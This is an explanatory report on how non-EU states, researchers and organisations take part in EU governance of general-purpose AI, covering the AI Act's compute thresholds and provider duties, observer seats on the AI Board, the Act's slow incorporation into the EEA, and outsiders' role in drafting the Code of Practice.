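# How non-EU states and researchers take part in EU general-purpose AI governance

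## What are the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, and why do they matter outside the EU?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists banned practices, such as social scoring, and "high-risk" uses, such as scoring exams or sorting CVs. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other companies' products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples.

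Companies outside the EU develop most of the strongest of these models, and the chapter binds them as soon as they offer a model in the EU, so their home governments have a stake in how the EU writes and applies the rules. Researchers outside the EU have knowledge that EU officials need, especially about how to test a model for dangerous abilities. These governments and researchers can take part in several ways, but none gives them a vote on the law.

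### What developers must do

Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, uses a rule of thumb. Under its guidance, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, typically takes that much computation. The rules may still exclude a narrow model above this threshold or cover a versatile one below it.

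The law applies to the "provider", the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Someone who adapts another company's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, which very few adaptations do.

Every provider has four main duties under the current wording of the law, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*. It must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers that release a model openly, including its weights (the learned parameters), under a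 free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

Systemic risk means large-scale risk from the most capable models, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning (a "qualified alert") from the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour, and to assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious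 incidents and protect both the models and the machines they run on.

The threshold of 10^25 is ten trillion trillion operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need about twelve days of continuous running to reach it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used roughly twice the threshold. It puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, at a little over three times the threshold, and xAI's Grok-3 at 46 times. Many of these figures are rough because developers often don't disclose the details. Where Epoch AI had to infer compute from test scores, its method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

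By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 public models above the threshold. Two came from the French company Mistral, one from the Saudi oil company Aramco, and the other 30 from the United States and China. The plainest reason the rules matter outside the EU is that, above the threshold, they apply almost entirely to companies from other countries.

Whether the threshold catches the right companies is disputed. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) called it a crude proxy, contrasting the 33 models with an intention to cover only 5 to 15 providers. Prović wrote the brief with Lisa Soder while working for the Commission's AI Office. The contrast looks overdrawn because it compares models with companies, and the 33 models came from twelve developers, which is within the intended range. Prović may still be right as the number of models grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts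 between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, although the Commission can raise the threshold and has to adjust it when technology makes that necessary.

### How the rules reach beyond the EU

Article 2 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A model is placed on the market when it is first made available in the EU, which the Commission interprets broadly to include downloads and access through a cloud service or an app. Even a model that a company uses only internally can count if it is essential to a service the company provides to others.

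The Act excludes models built solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A university in Toronto that trains a model purely for its own experiments therefore has no obligations under the Act. The pre-market exclusion is less clear-cut for frontier developers, because they must notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, which can be well before release.

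A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a model there. Under Article 54, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers the authorities' reasoned requests. The authorities may contact the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. Open-source providers are exempt from this requirement too, unless their model carries systemic risk.

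A foreign company's representative in the EU gives regulators a contact within their own jurisdiction and a way to learn of possible breaches. The role gives neither the company nor its home government a say in the rules.

### Who enforces the rules, and since when

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, advises on how to apply the Act and coordinates between countries. National authorities mostly supervise AI products and their uses, and can ask the AI Office to obtain information about an underlying model.

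The Commission's AI Office is the main body for outsiders interested in frontier models to deal with, because the Commission has exclusive competence over the models themselves and national authorities have been slow to organise. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission of their single contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

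Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to fine them began a year later, on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. Its powers to demand information, evaluate models and restrict their access to the market began the same day. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but this extension matters little for frontier models, which developers replace within months.

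The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), a July 2026 law also known as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed much of the Act's timetable. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left all three general-purpose dates unchanged, although some accounts of "the delay of the AI Act" give the impression that everything moved.

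The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office sent providers its first formal requests for information only three weeks later, on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). A team that small could clearly use outside expertise in dealing with the largest technology companies in the world.

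### The Code of Practice

The Act states its duties in broad terms. For instance, it requires a provider to assess systemic risks but does not specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published on 10 July 2025, provides the detail. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from more than a thousand participants inside and outside the EU. The Commission and the AI Board then confirmed that it was adequate.

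The Code of Practice has three chapters. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter covers matters such as how a company's web crawlers collect training data. Both apply to all providers. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and is by far the most demanding. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes its steps. Before release, a company must set out in a written framework how it will identify and test for risks, and what level of risk it will accept. It then runs the tests and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework and a report on each model. The company has two days to report a serious incident that affects critical infrastructure.

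Signing the Code is voluntary and mainly affects how the AI Office supervises a company. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must explain what it does instead, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's one by one, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

A company has the same legal duties whether or not it signs a code of practice. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but its obligations under Articles 53 and 55 remain the same. Signing also does not create a presumption of conformity, which would require the authorities to start by assuming that the company complies. Only harmonised standards, a type of officially recognised European technical standard, can create that presumption. In 2026, the legislators described codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". They also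 removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding act, so the Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

In practice the Code has more influence than its legal status suggests. Prović argued that it shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act, and that the prospect of closer scrutiny would push most providers towards it. The signatures partly support this. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States and Cohere from Canada. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, which all had models on Epoch AI's list, are not among the signatories. Still, anyone who helped shape the Code's wording has influenced what most of the leading American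 developers have promised to do.

### Who the outsiders are, and what taking part means

"Non-EU" covers four groups with different rights. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, the EEA EFTA states, belong to the EU's single market without being EU members. The legislators marked the 2026 amendments as a "text with EEA relevance", which signals that they expect these three countries to adopt the rules. That still requires a joint decision under the EEA Agreement. In the meantime, their governments can follow the work closely, including as observers on the AI Board, but they have no vote on laws they will probably have to apply.

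Candidate countries, such as Ukraine, Serbia and Albania, have to bring their law into line with the EU's before they can join, so they have good reason to follow the AI Act early. Until they join, though, they are legally third countries like any other, and they can attend the EU's meetings on AI governance only if the EU invites them.

The remaining third countries include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and Switzerland, which belongs to EFTA but not the EEA. Their governments have no built-in place in the Act's institutions, so they depend on invitations, cooperation agreements or political pressure.

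The last group is individuals and organisations based in any of these countries, who are often better placed than their governments. A professor in Canada, for example, can be more closely involved in the wording of an EU document than the Canadian government is. Much depends on the terms of each call or consultation. When the Commission prepared its guidelines on general-purpose models in April and May 2025, it invited comments from academics, civil society, other experts, companies and public authorities. Any natural or legal person can also complain to the AI Office about breaches that fall under its exclusive supervision.

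It also helps to separate five levels of participation, because official descriptions tend to run them together under words like "involved" or "consulted".

| Level | What the participant can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attending | Listen and usually speak, without a vote | An observer at the AI Board |
| Commenting | Send views that officials may use or ignore | A reply to a public consultation |
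| Advising | Give expert advice in a formal role | A member of the Scientific Panel |
| Drafting | Write or edit the text itself | An expert who led work on the Code |
| Deciding | Vote, or take a decision with legal effect | The Commission when it fines a provider |

Influence does not increase steadily from one row to the next. A good written comment can end up in the final text, while an observer may attend every meeting without changing anything. Advice sometimes has legal consequences, since a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel can lead the Commission to place a model under the heavier duties. The experts who drafted the Code had a lot of influence over its content, but they had no say in whether the Commission and the AI Board would accept it.

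None of the four groups can take part in the decisions. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt the law. The Commission enforces it against providers, and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final ruling on how to interpret it.

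## Which non-EU governments sit in on the EU's AI Board?

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have sat on the AI Board as observers since its first meeting in September 2024. Ukraine joined them in October 2025, and in June 2026 the Board's Cypriot chair announced that Moldova had observer status. Switzerland and the United Kingdom appear to have no standing seat.

The Board only advises. According to the European Commission, it discusses guidelines and drafts of the secondary legislation that fills in the AI Act's details. A seat is therefore useful mainly because an observer can learn what the Commission is planning, and raise a problem, while the text can still change.

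### Who votes and who may attend

The Act itself gives no seat to any country outside the EU. *Article 65*, as published by the European Commission with the July 2026 amendments, gives the Board one representative per member state, one of whom chairs it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, attends as an observer, and the AI Office runs the secretariat. Neither has a vote. The Board may invite other national and EU authorities, bodies or experts "on a case by case basis" when a topic concerns them.

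Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway have standing seats as observers on the European AI Board and all its sub-groups, under Article 9 of the *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024). The article also lets the AI Office admit candidate countries and other non-EU countries if the Commission's departments and the Board agree. The country's involvement must be in the EU's interest, "in particular based on an international agreement, an administrative arrangement or Union legislation".

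Two-thirds of the member states' representatives could change the Board's rules without amending the AI Act, so even Norway's seat is less secure than it looks. There is no sign that anyone wants to remove it. The Board created a sub-group in March 2025 to review its rules, but the dispute that followed was about how to choose the chair. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that member states still could not agree in November 2025 on how to approach the changes.

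The Board first tries to reach its positions by consensus. If that fails, or if any member asks for a formal vote, a simple majority of members (14 of 27) decides.

### What observers can do and what they see

Observers have no vote, but they may join the discussion and offer expertise. Invited experts have fewer rights, since they may speak only with the chair's permission and may not help formulate the Board's positions.

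Only Board members have a right to suggest agenda items and to receive the papers a week ahead. Before the Board adopts the agenda, members can also ask the chair to exclude observers from an item or from the whole meeting. Excluded observers get minutes with those items removed. Everyone attending has a duty of confidentiality, so a Norwegian official, for example, can't freely share the contents of a provider's documents.

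All three EEA EFTA states attended the Board's first meeting, according to the European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024). Norway sent its digital ministry, Iceland its diplomatic mission to the EU, and Liechtenstein its office for financial market innovation. The Board doesn't pay anyone for attending and covers travel only in exceptional cases. A very small administration would probably find it harder to follow all the sub-groups as well than to get the right to do so.

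General-purpose models have come up at several Board meetings. In December 2024, the chairs and vice-chairs of the groups drafting the Code reported on their progress (European Commission, *Second meeting of the AI Board*, 2024). Norway, alongside Austria, also presented that day on AI literacy, meaning people's basic understanding of AI.

The minutes of 24 March 2025, in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), give the fullest picture. They list all three EEA EFTA states as present, but not Romania, a full member. The AI Office presented its recent and upcoming work, including the third draft of the Code, the guidelines on general-purpose models and the call for members of the Scientific Panel. Its safety team gave a technical briefing on recent developments in AI. Several members asked for longer consultation periods and more consultation of member states. The AI Office also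 scheduled an online briefing on the third draft for 3 April, for the Board and its sub-group on general-purpose AI, the "GPAI Steering Group". Observer status covers sub-groups, so the three countries were entitled to attend that briefing too.

In the spring of 2025, a Norwegian official could hear the AI Office explain the draft Code and respond to it, months before providers had to decide whether to sign. The minutes attribute comments to "several AI Board members" and never name a country, so they don't show whether any non-EU official changed the text. At the same meeting, the Board agreed that members who want their position on record must say so when they speak. When the Board confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the Code was adequate, only the member states could vote.

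### How the Board decides on requests

Non-EU countries can ask to join the AI Board, as Ukraine did in March 2025. By June it was seeking permanent status that would include the sub-groups, and member states were due to consider this on 30 June, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *Ukraine asks to join EU AI policy coordinating body*. Ukraine's stated aim was to align its rules with the AI Act and join the EU's digital single market.

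Ukraine first took part in a Board meeting on 24 October 2025, seven months after asking to. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation says in *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025) that the Commission granted the country its status on the Board. Ukraine's delegation presented plans for a law modelled on the AI Act, a national AI strategy and the country's own large language model. It also asked for help in building regulatory institutions and a "sandbox", a scheme in which companies test AI products under a regulator's supervision. According to a summary by ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, members also heard about the first months of the general-purpose AI rules, which concern frontier developers.

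Much less is public about Moldova, also a candidate for EU membership. Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reports that, at the Board's eighth meeting on 11 June 2026, the Cypriot presidency announced Moldova's observer status. The Commission also presented the newly appointed Scientific Panel at that meeting.

The Board has met twice since, on 17 September and 18 November 2026. The European Commission's page on the Board lists no new observers, but the page is not a reliable record of membership because it still omitted Ukraine and Moldova in early December 2026.

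EU bodies are not guaranteed a seat on the Board. In March 2025 the Board considered a request for observer status from the secretariats of the two committees that led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act: Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). The Board decided to analyse the request further and did not admit them at that meeting. Later in the meeting, it agreed by consensus to let the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators observe the sub-group on sandboxes.

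The minutes don't record why member states treated Norway more favourably than the European Parliament. The reason may be practical rather than a matter of trust. The Parliament scrutinises how the Commission carries out the law, and officials may speak less freely in front of it. Norway doesn't raise that difficulty, as a country that will have to apply the same rules.

### Where the AI Act stands in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

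The EEA EFTA states do not apply the Act yet. An EU law takes effect in these countries only after it is added, in several steps, to the EEA Agreement, the treaty that extends the EU's single market to them.

The governments must first decide whether the law concerns the single market. The Commission did not originally mark the AI Act as relevant to the EEA. The Council did so in December 2022, and a Norwegian government working group reached the same view in autumn 2023, according to a ministry note in *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, from Europalov, a Norwegian database that follows EU legislation. The Act's provisions on policing and criminal procedure probably fall outside the EEA Agreement.

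The EEA Joint Committee, which represents the three countries and the EU, then decides to incorporate the law. Because the AI Act is a regulation, the Committee has to incorporate it as it stands and can add only "adaptation texts", which adjust matters such as who exercises a power. The observer seats therefore matter more to Norway than to most outsiders, because it is too late to argue about what the Act requires by the time it reaches the Joint Committee.

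Finally, national parliaments may have to consent. Norway's ministry concluded that the AI Act needs parliamentary consent because it requires changes to Norwegian law and has budget costs. The Joint Committee's decision cannot take effect until the parliaments concerned have agreed.

Adding EU acts to the EEA Agreement is slow. After the Joint Committee's meeting of 5 June 2026, 556 acts already applied in the EU but were not yet in the Agreement, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* (2026). Stortinget's *Informasjonspakke fra faggruppe på EØS/EU* (2026), a briefing for Norway's parliament, shows that 214 of the 595 acts outstanding in April were less than six months late. But the list still includes rules on genetically modified food from 2003.

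Parliamentary consent adds further delay. By mid-April 2026, 26 of the Joint Committee's decisions had missed the six-month deadline for it, up from 19 in October 2025. The Commission has been losing patience with the delays. "There is no room for complacency", Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis told ministers in November 2025, according to minutes from the EEA Council (2026), the Agreement's highest political body.

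On 27 May 2026 that Council stressed the importance of incorporating the AI Act and the EU's laws on digital services and digital markets. The Digital Services Act has applied in full inside the EU since February 2024 and was still waiting to be incorporated, which suggests that incorporating the AI Act may also be slow.

The AI Act was not yet part of the EEA Agreement on 12 November 2026, when the Norwegian ministry last updated its note in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026). Norway has drafted a national law to implement the Act but has not set a date for it.

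### Who would supervise general-purpose models for Norway?

No authority supervises providers in Norway under the AI Act, because the Act does not yet apply there. Who will supervise them later is one of the harder questions in the negotiations. If the Commission did it, as it does in the EU, an institution Norway does not belong to would hold direct power over Norwegian companies. In 2024 the ministry concluded that this part of the Act would need an adaptation text.

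The EEA often solves this problem by giving the Commission's role to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that the three countries follow EEA rules. The governments could do so again, perhaps with the AI Office doing the technical work, but they have not announced a solution. In November 2026 the Norwegian ministry was still assessing how to adapt the Commission's powers to evaluate models and fine providers.

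Norway's national regulator, the communications authority Nkom, will have a smaller part. It expects national supervision to focus on high-risk systems and to cover general-purpose models only indirectly, for example when a company builds a language model into a product.

The answer makes little practical difference for now. The ministry knows of few or no Norwegian providers of such models, and the American and Chinese companies that offer theirs in Norway mostly offer them in the EU too, where the AI Office can already act. The question would become pressing if a Norwegian company trained a large model, or if a provider treated its Norwegian customers worse than its EU customers.

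### Switzerland and the United Kingdom

Neither country appears in the Board's rules or in the participant lists for September 2024 and March 2025. The lists would not show a one-off invitation to a sub-group, so some contact is possible, but they make a standing role very unlikely for that period. Nothing since then suggests that either country has gained one.

Switzerland is outside the EEA and deals with the EU through separate agreements, and the United Kingdom left the single market after Brexit, so neither has to adopt the AI Act. Both could still qualify for a seat under the Board's rules, which allow for "other non-Union countries" as well as candidate countries. It is unclear whether either has asked for one. The UK cooperates with the EU on AI safety through other channels.

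### Does a seat depend on alignment or on expertise?

Legal alignment with the EU explains the choice of observers much better than knowledge of frontier models does. Three of the five observers have to adopt the EU's single-market laws, and the other two must adopt EU law before they can join the EU. The United Kingdom, whose AI Security Institute tests frontier models, would have been an obvious first choice if the Board had chosen governments for their knowledge of them. Ukraine, which is an observer, used part of its first meeting to ask for help in setting up regulators.

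However, alignment does not automatically bring a seat. Ukraine had to apply and wait, and other EU candidate countries such as Serbia and Albania are not among the known observers. Five governments are also a small sample. Countries that plan to copy the AI Act have more reason to ask for a seat, so the Board may never have had to choose between an aligned country and one with AI expertise.

If Britain or Switzerland applied to sit in on its meetings, the Board would have to decide whether knowledge of frontier models is enough to make a country's presence "in the interest of the Union" when that country has no plan to adopt the Union's rules.

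## How did people outside the EU help to write the Code of Practice?

The drafting of the Code was much more open to outsiders than the AI Board is. Academics and independent experts from any country could take part, and some of them wrote the text. Nine people led the Safety and Security chapter. Two were Canadian, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and four were EU citizens with positions in Britain or the United States.

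Organisations from outside the EU faced stricter rules. A campaign group needed a physical presence in the EU, and a company needed at least a plan to do business there. Foreign public bodies could attend as observers if the AI Office invited them, but the Commission does not appear to have named any it invited.

### From the call to the final text

On 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force, the AI Office opened applications to help write the Code of Practice. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* gave applicants until 25 August, less than four weeks during the European summer holidays. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals "worldwide" applied, according to the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024).

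A public consultation ran alongside the call until 18 September. Anyone with an interest in the Code could reply, including people who would not qualify to help draft it. The drafters based their first text on the roughly 430 replies.

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*. The plenary had four working groups, and participants could join as many as they liked. The first covered transparency and copyright. The other three dealt only with models that carry systemic risk, and covered how to assess the risks, how to reduce them technically, and how a company should manage them internally.

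In each round of drafting, the chairs of the working groups published a draft, discussed it with participants online, collected written comments and met the providers separately. Then they revised the text.

| Draft | Published | Comments due | Time allowed | Written comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days | 354 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days | 229 general, 150 on risk assessment |
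| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days | 158 general, 107 on risk assessment |

The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) gives the count for the first draft. The later counts come from correspondence on AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents, where the researcher Mateus Carvalho listed the files he wanted from the Commission. They are approximate and may leave out comments sent to the other working groups, so they should not be compared with the 354. Between the second and third drafts, though, comments fell by about 30% on both forms. The shorter deadline may explain some of the drop. Participants may also have been tired of the process, or content with the text.

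The second and third rounds of comments were longer than the two weeks set out in the call, although the second ran over Christmas and New Year. The chairs expected to publish the third draft in the week of 17 February but published it about three weeks late. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) still gave May as the date for the final Code. The final Code came out on 10 July, 102 days after comments had closed, and the chairs published no further draft in between.

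### Who was allowed to take part

Every organisation had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of organisations that try to influence its policies. The other rules depended on the type of participant.

To take part, model providers needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Offering a model on the EU market was enough. A provider that had not yet done so could point to "genuine steps" towards it, such as having released a model elsewhere and started to set up an EU office or appoint a legal representative. Trade associations needed a similar link, as did companies that build products on other companies' models, but a commercial agreement or partnership in the EU could be enough. They also had to show why the Code mattered to them.

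Civil society groups and organisations of copyright holders had to meet the strictest eligibility requirements. They had to be established or physically present in the EU, have a legitimate interest in the Code, and represent a wider group of people whom it would affect.

Academics and independent experts needed no connection with the EU. They had to show that they knew about at least one of the working groups' topics, for example through publications, a university post or research projects. They took part as individuals rather than on behalf of their employers. The same rule covered "related organisations with relevant expertise", a phrase the call does not define.

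People outside the EU could apply to help write the Code of Practice. A university researcher in Nairobi, for example, qualified if she had published on how to test language models for dangerous abilities. She didn't have to register anywhere or travel, and she could join all three working groups on systemic risk and volunteer to chair one. She was not paid and could not attend the workshops for providers.

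A civil society group in Nairobi with no EU office cannot apply in the civil society category, however many people it represents. If it does serious research on AI, it can register and apply as an organisation with relevant expertise, although the AI Office decides whether it qualifies. A staff member with the right background can apply as an individual expert. The group can also reply to the public consultation, or ask a European organisation with similar aims to pass on its views.

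A Korean company that has developed a general-purpose model qualifies only if it already offers the model in the EU or can prove that it is preparing to. It then gets more access than the other two, because it can join the working groups and meet the chairs in the provider workshops.

The AI Office based these differences on the purpose of the AI Act, which regulates the EU's single market. It reasoned that the Code affects a campaign group only if the group is present in the EU. This makes sense for copyright, where European publishers and authors have rights under European law. It is less convincing for systemic risk, because a model that helped someone build a biological weapon would endanger people in Kenya too.

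Some international non-profits took part. Partnership on AI, based in San Francisco, attended the plenaries, contributed to all four working groups and commented in writing on several drafts, according to its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. It is unclear whether it qualified to take part through its expertise or through a presence in Europe.

### Who wrote the text

The AI Office chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs from the academics and independent experts who had volunteered. It looked for expertise, independence and the ability to run a large discussion. It set no condition on nationality, but wanted a range of countries and a balance of men and women. The work was unpaid and took time every week, with some intensive periods. It began in September 2024 and was due to end the following spring, but continued until July.

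Before the AI Office announced the names, three members of the European Parliament questioned whether the group would have enough international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

The call described the chairs' main task as "synthesising" what participants sent in, but the chairs also had to choose between comments, because publishers and AI companies wanted opposite things. Participants never voted on the text, though the final Code was supposed to reflect their comments "as far as possible". The chairs' choices were limited because the AI Act fixed the duties that the Code could explain, the AI Office proposed an initial list of systemic risks, and the Commission and the AI Board had to approve the result.

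The cover of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) names the nine people who led the chapter. The table gives each person's nationality and position as the European Commission listed them in September 2024.

| Name | Role | Nationality | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Samwald | Chair, risk assessment | Austria | Medical University of Vienna |
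| Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Italy | University of Oxford, UK |
| Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Germany | Independent systems designer |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical mitigation | Canada | Université de Montréal and Mila, a research institute in Canada |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, technical mitigation | Italy and Germany | KIRA Center, a non-profit in Berlin |
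| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, technical mitigation | Canada | Doctoral student, University of Cambridge, UK |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair, governance | Netherlands | Stanford University, US |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, governance | Sweden | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security, US |
| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair, governance | Germany | Doctoral student, Stanford University, US |

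The members of this group were all European by nationality except for two Canadians, but most worked outside the EU, and only Samwald and Privitera held posts at institutions inside it. Where they worked is probably a better guide to what they brought to the text than their nationality, because much of the research on frontier models takes place in North America and Britain.

Three of the nine had also worked for the British government. Zacherl had helped to build the technical research team at the UK AI Safety Institute, Rajkumar had co-founded the institute while advising the minister responsible for technology, and Anderljung had been seconded to the Cabinet Office. Their work on the Code, which contains the EU's most detailed rules on frontier models, gave the EU experience that few people in any member state had. The United Kingdom has no known seat on the AI Board, and their role gave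 it no say in the text, because they took part as individuals and the AI Office required them to be independent.

The two remaining vice-chairs in the first working group also had links outside the EU. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was the only American among the thirteen, and Céline Castets-Renard, who is French, taught law at the University of Ottawa. The foreign experts chosen all came from, or worked in, a few rich English-speaking countries and Quebec. Nobody on the list came from Asia, Africa or Latin America, or had a main position there, though the Nairobi researcher could have applied for one of these roles.

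### Foreign public bodies as observers

The AI Office could also invite public bodies that worked on the risks of the most capable models to join the plenary as observers. By March 2025 it had invited such bodies "from all over the world", according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission does not appear to have published their names. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, fit the description well, so at least one was probably invited, but there is no public proof that any particular institute took part.

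The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* invited written comments from both observers and participants, through the same online platform and by the same deadline. Because nobody voted, observers had nearly the same formal position as ordinary participants, and neither group had a place in the provider workshops.

Member states could also take part through the AI Board. The chairs presented the first draft to the Board's sub-group on general-purpose AI on 27 November 2024. The three EEA EFTA states could follow the work there too, but a British or Japanese agency needed an invitation from the AI Office to join the plenary.

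Governments could also influence the Code without attending meetings. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the drafting to take account of international approaches. The call gave the example of the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, an initiative of the G7, which includes the United States, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. The first draft added standards and metrics developed by AI safety institutes. An institute that published a good test for dangerous abilities could therefore hope the drafters would use it, whether or not the institute attended the meetings.

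### How many participants came from outside the EU?

There seems to be no public count of participants by country. The usual figure of about 1,000 covers all nationalities and includes the observers and representatives of member states.

The Commission could probably produce a count, since Carvalho's correspondence on AsktheEU shows that it holds a list of all participants. In December 2025 he asked for the names of the academics and other experts who had contributed. In February 2026 the Commission asked him to reduce his request to 15 documents, which he said was too few for his research. It later sent him several batches of files. Without a published breakdown, readers can't tell whether the open rule for academics drew in hundreds of researchers from other continents or a few dozen people at well-known universities.

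Participants had trouble finding out who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz, the secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, she said she wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards. A researcher outside the EU looking for allies would have had the same difficulty.

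The same investigation gives the only useful figure on nationality. Fifteen US companies were on the reported list for the provider workshops, nearly half of the total.

### The dispute over unequal access

The workshops for model providers caused most of the trouble. The AI Office had announced them in the original call, on the grounds that providers would have to follow the Code. The first took place on 23 October 2024, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). That was three weeks before the first draft appeared, so providers could speak to the chairs before the other participants had a text to discuss.

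Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl published their investigation in April 2025. It contrasted the workshops with the access given to some 350 other organisations. In the large online meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process.

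The European Commission had described the same kind of meeting differently, as a chance to give spoken feedback and ask the chairs questions. Both descriptions can be true, because participants could apply for a slot to speak, but the investigators found that the deadline sometimes passed before the draft was available.

Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunities "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's own call, which gave providers a channel that nobody else had. The AI Act itself offered a better defence because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, it gives providers the leading role in drawing up a code and other groups a supporting one. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank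 Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all.

The Commission said in December 2024 that all plenary participants would receive the minutes of the workshops. Four months later, the investigators' sources said participants had not received them. The Commission had minutes of five workshops by early 2026, when Carvalho asked for them, but this doesn't show whether participants ever saw them.

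The companies had the opposite complaint. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google objected that other participants "heavily outweighed" the model developers. Google was right about the numbers. If fifteen companies were nearly half of the providers on the workshop list, there were a little over thirty providers, or roughly 3% of the 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory replied that only a superficial reading of the figures supported the complaint, because the companies had far better access. Headcount does matter little when there are no votes and a company can explain its objections directly to the chairs and refuse to sign the result.

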